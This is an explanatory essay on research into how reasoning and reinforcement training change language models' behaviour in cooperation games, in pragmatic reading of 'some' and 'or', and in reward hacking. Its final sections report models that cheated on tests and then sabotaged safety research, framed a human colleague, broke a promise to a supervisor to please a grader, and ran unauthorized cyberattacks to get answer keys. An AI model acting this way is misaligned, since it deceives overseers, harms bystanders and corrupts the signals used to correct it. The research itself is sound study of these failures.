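Economists use simple games to study when people sacrifice their own gains for others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In a public goods game, players can pay into a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally.

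Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play single-round versions of these games, 100 times each. In their public goods game, contributions were doubled and split equally among four players, so a player got back only half a point for each point contributed. They also used the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another.

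| Models compared | Same weights? | Cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | Contributed, public goods | Share given, dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | No | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | No | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | No | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Yes | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

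The large drops in cooperation all come from pairs of different models. In the one pair with the same weights, thinking lowered cooperation by only 4 and 6 points, barely more than chance would produce. It reduced giving in the dictator game more clearly.

In a second comparison using the same weights, Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to work through the public goods game in steps. Its contribution rate fell from 96% with no steps to 33% with fifteen. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, so thinking can reduce cooperation without reasoning training. However, GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and one list ended with an instruction to ensure its self-interest, which may have caused the drop.

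### Whether the models only calculated

Maximizing points could explain why DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the first two games, but it doesn't explain all of the reasoning models' choices. A player who cared only about points would give nothing in the dictator game and would never pay to punish someone for mistreating a third person. DeepSeek-R1 gave away 28% of its money and paid for the punishment in all 100 trials. OpenAI's o1 gave away 42% and punished in 59 of 100 trials. In repeated games, o1 also contributed more when it played alongside GPT-4o.

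A correct calculation doesn't determine what a model chooses, because the choice also depends on the model's goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in 96% of trials after thinking about a game whose payoffs are easy to work out.

Repeated games make selfishness less profitable, because other players can respond. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, a player joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and earned

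(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × *T* / *N*

where *c* is the player's contribution, *T* the group's total contribution and *N* its number of members. In one of the groups, members could also pay to reward or punish each other.

Four models without reasoning training contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed less, averaging 5.4 and 9.2. This comparison is again between different models. Within a single model, OpenAI's o3-mini, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though they varied widely at high effort.

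Yet o3-mini's average payoff per round fell from 43.7 tokens at low reasoning effort to 37.0 at high effort, below the 40 that players would earn if nobody contributed. Punishment must have caused the shortfall, because contributions raise the average payoff and rewards leave it unchanged. Each punishment took one token from the punisher and three from the victim.

### Newer models in the same games

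Later results don't support a general link between reasoning and selfishness. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them repeated. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%. Among newer models, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro about 56% and Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%.

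*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) notes that newer models differ from older ones in other ways besides reasoning, including training data, size, preference training and safety tuning.

The models also behaved differently at the end of a game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first of ten rounds and more than half the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it fails to take into account that nobody can retaliate after the last round.

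A model's cooperation also depends heavily on how researchers set up the game. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma but 8.3% in Affonso's games. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when it answered without written reasoning. Across a wider set of models, though, removing reasoning made cooperation in two other games vary greatly from run to run.

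The drop in cooperation fails the first test because it doesn't recur reliably across games and models. It may pass the second, since mathematics problems don't reward defection, but outsiders don't know everything the closed models were trained on. It fails the third in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cooperated almost every time when thinking was off. The access view explains these results well. Pretraining exposed the models to plenty of game theory, and thinking sometimes leads them to apply it.

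### Literal readings of "some" and "or"

Reasoning training may also affect how models read ordinary words. Someone who hears "some students passed" usually concludes that not all of them did, although the sentence would be literally true if they all had. "Or" usually suggests "not both" in the same way. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 open reasoning models on such sentences. A typical question asked whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play, where "yes" is the everyday reading and "no" is the literal one.

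Thinking made 30 of the 40 models more literal about at least one of the two words. Four became less literal, one shifted in only one answer format, and five showed no significant change. The table shows the change in the share of everyday readings and includes two closed models.

| Model | Comparison | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off → on | −28.2 points | −36.4 points |
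| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off → on | −51.3 points | −46.5 points |
| GPT-5 | Minimal → high effort | −20.6 points | −18.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Thinking off → on | +8.9 points | +1.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Thinking off → on | +21.2 points | +10.6 points |

The models hadn't become worse at understanding people in general. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B was 17.5 points more accurate on one set of indirect answers and 10.7 points more accurate on figurative language.

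Kou and colleagues set out three rival hypotheses before the main experiments. The first was that working out what a speaker means takes effort, as some experiments on people suggest, so more thinking should produce more everyday readings. In most models, it produced fewer. The second was that the direction of the shift depends on ability, with small models becoming more literal and large ones less so. But Qwen3-32B shifted further toward literal readings than Qwen3-8B.

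The third hypothesis is that a model starts with the everyday reading and cancels it after checking what the words strictly imply, and that training with verifiable rewards might teach this habit. Thinking traces fit the first part of this hypothesis. When the researchers cut Qwen3-8B's traces short and had it answer, it gave the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with no trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% after the full trace.

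Some of the shift could come from a growing preference for answering "no". When the researchers reworded the question so that "no" was the everyday answer, Qwen3-8B gave the everyday reading 22.7 points more often with thinking on. In a three-way choice without "yes" or "no" labels, it again became more literal, by 34 points for "some". But the task there was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which encourages a literal answer. The evidence from GPT-5 is stronger, because it became more literal in both formats even though thinking made it more inclined to say "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6's apparent move towards everyday readings was largely a shift towards "yes", and it became more literal in the three-way choice.

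### Where the literal habit comes from

If verifiable rewards create the habit, a model's immediate answers should become more literal during RLVR. Kou and colleagues measured this at successive training stages and got mixed results. The raw OLMo-3 model gave the everyday reading of "some" 75.6% of the time. The rate fell to 39.7% after fine-tuning on thinking traces. Preference training raised it to 53.8%, and RLVR lowered it to 32.1%.

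But when developers applied RLVR on mathematics directly to the raw OLMo-3 model, the rate stayed at 78.2%. In Tulu 3, preference training lowered the rate and RLVR didn't change it. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised the rate in a Qwen2.5 model from 41.0% to 85.9%. All these figures are rough, because they are based on only 26 to 33 sentences per word. Verifiable rewards therefore don't seem to create the habit by themselves, though they may strengthen it in a model that has already learned to imitate thinking traces.

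OLMo-3's thinking version is a good candidate for having a new disposition. The literal reading appears in its immediate answers, so it passes the third test. It probably passes the second, since correct answers to mathematics problems don't depend on how a model interprets "some" in conversation, although the word may have had its literal meaning in the traces it imitated. The result on the first test is weaker, because the shift to literal readings affects "some" and "or" but in many models doesn't extend to similar words such as "may".

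This model is also a real example in which comparing answers with thinking on and off misses the effect of training. Training as a whole more than halved the rate of everyday readings of "some", but the effect of thinking on those readings shrank from 32.1 points to 2.6 between preference training and the end of RLVR.

### Cheating that spreads

The strongest evidence that training can create new dispositions comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. On a coding task, for example, the model can write a program that quits before the tests run, so no test fails. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned such tricks also misbehaved in unrelated situations.

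Anthropic's researchers told models about ways to cheat, either in their prompts or through synthetic documents, then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own production training. The models that learned to cheat went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe this experiment and repeat its design with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

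When the experiment was repeated, models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but their misconduct beyond cheating varied. The table covers the OLMo-3 models. Its last column comes from a test in which the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules.

| Model | How it learned of the tricks | Average misconduct, six tests | Framed a colleague |
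|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| 7B, two runs | Documents | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| 32B, two runs | Documents | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

As a control, the researchers ran the same training with the flaws removed. The 32B model trained on documents was clearly worse than its control. The comparison was less clear for the 7B model, because its control had also drifted towards misconduct. OpenAI's gpt-oss models didn't learn to cheat from the documents alone.

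In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a more consistent effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were doing so almost every time. Misconduct rose as the cheating began, but not in runs that never learned to cheat.

These results pass the second test, since nobody rewarded the models for framing colleagues. They partly pass the first, because the misconduct appears in very different situations but not in every model. There is less evidence on the third. Jose and Stastny cite Chua and colleagues (2025), who found that misconduct spread in reasoning models, but the clearest clue comes from Golechha and colleagues. Some of their models tried to solve the problem honestly in the trace and then cheated in the answer, so the cheating didn't depend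 on a written argument for it.

### Remedies and the meaning of a reward

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the cheating, training on human feedback about safety in varied situations, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. A model trained with inoculation prompting still learns to cheat but misbehaves much less in other situations. Jose and Stastny reproduced this result, and their inoculated models scored close to models that had never cheated, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit.

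If the remedy works, the disposition a model acquires depends not only on the reward but also on whether the model associates the rewarded act with wrongdoing. Jose and Stastny tried to change that association in advance by fine-tuning a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debates. After it learned to cheat, however, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. The fine-tuning had changed what the model said about cheating, but apparently not the association that shaped its later conduct.

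They had more success creating a new association. After reading documents that described reward hackers as people who judge acts by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave more consequence-based reasons in moral dilemmas. Learning to cheat without those documents had no such effect. Training on code can therefore change the reasons a model gives for its moral choices, even when none of the rewards concern morality.

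### Ordinary training and the wish to please the grader

These experiments used tasks with known flaws, and some models had read about how to exploit them. In ordinary RLVR, cheating rarely earns a reward when a checker compares the model's answer to the correct solution of a mathematics problem. The experiments show what reinforcement learning can do when its rewards are faulty, but they don't support a conclusion about all reasoning training.

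The difference is one of degree, because large training runs include many imperfect graders. Even a perfect grader can't tell a model that wants to do the task from one that wants a high score, since both give the same answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a feature *f*, such as a certain coding style, and another authority prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

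grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader rewards *f*) − (rate of *f* when the grader rewards the alternative)

The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, which widened the gap from 16 to 78 percentage points.

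On the coding-style tests, the gaps between authorities other than the grader barely changed, which suggests that training had made the grader's wishes in particular matter more, rather than just making a later version apply what it had read more consistently. This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning without deliberately planted flaws can create a new disposition, although the early version had already begun training and the trend was weaker on some tasks. The third test is hard to apply because o3 has no setting without thinking. In a separate set of tests, two versions reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please them in 39–42%, so they sometimes acted to please graders without stating any reasoning about them.

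The disposition may also be narrow. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production tasks known to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model carried out unauthorized cyberattacks to obtain answer keys, which it never did before this training. It behaved well when there was no clear grader or no reward to gain from misconduct, and the researchers found no sign of the research sabotage reported in Anthropic's earlier study. A tendency that appears only under certain conditions is still a disposition, but a test without a visible grader would not have detected it here.
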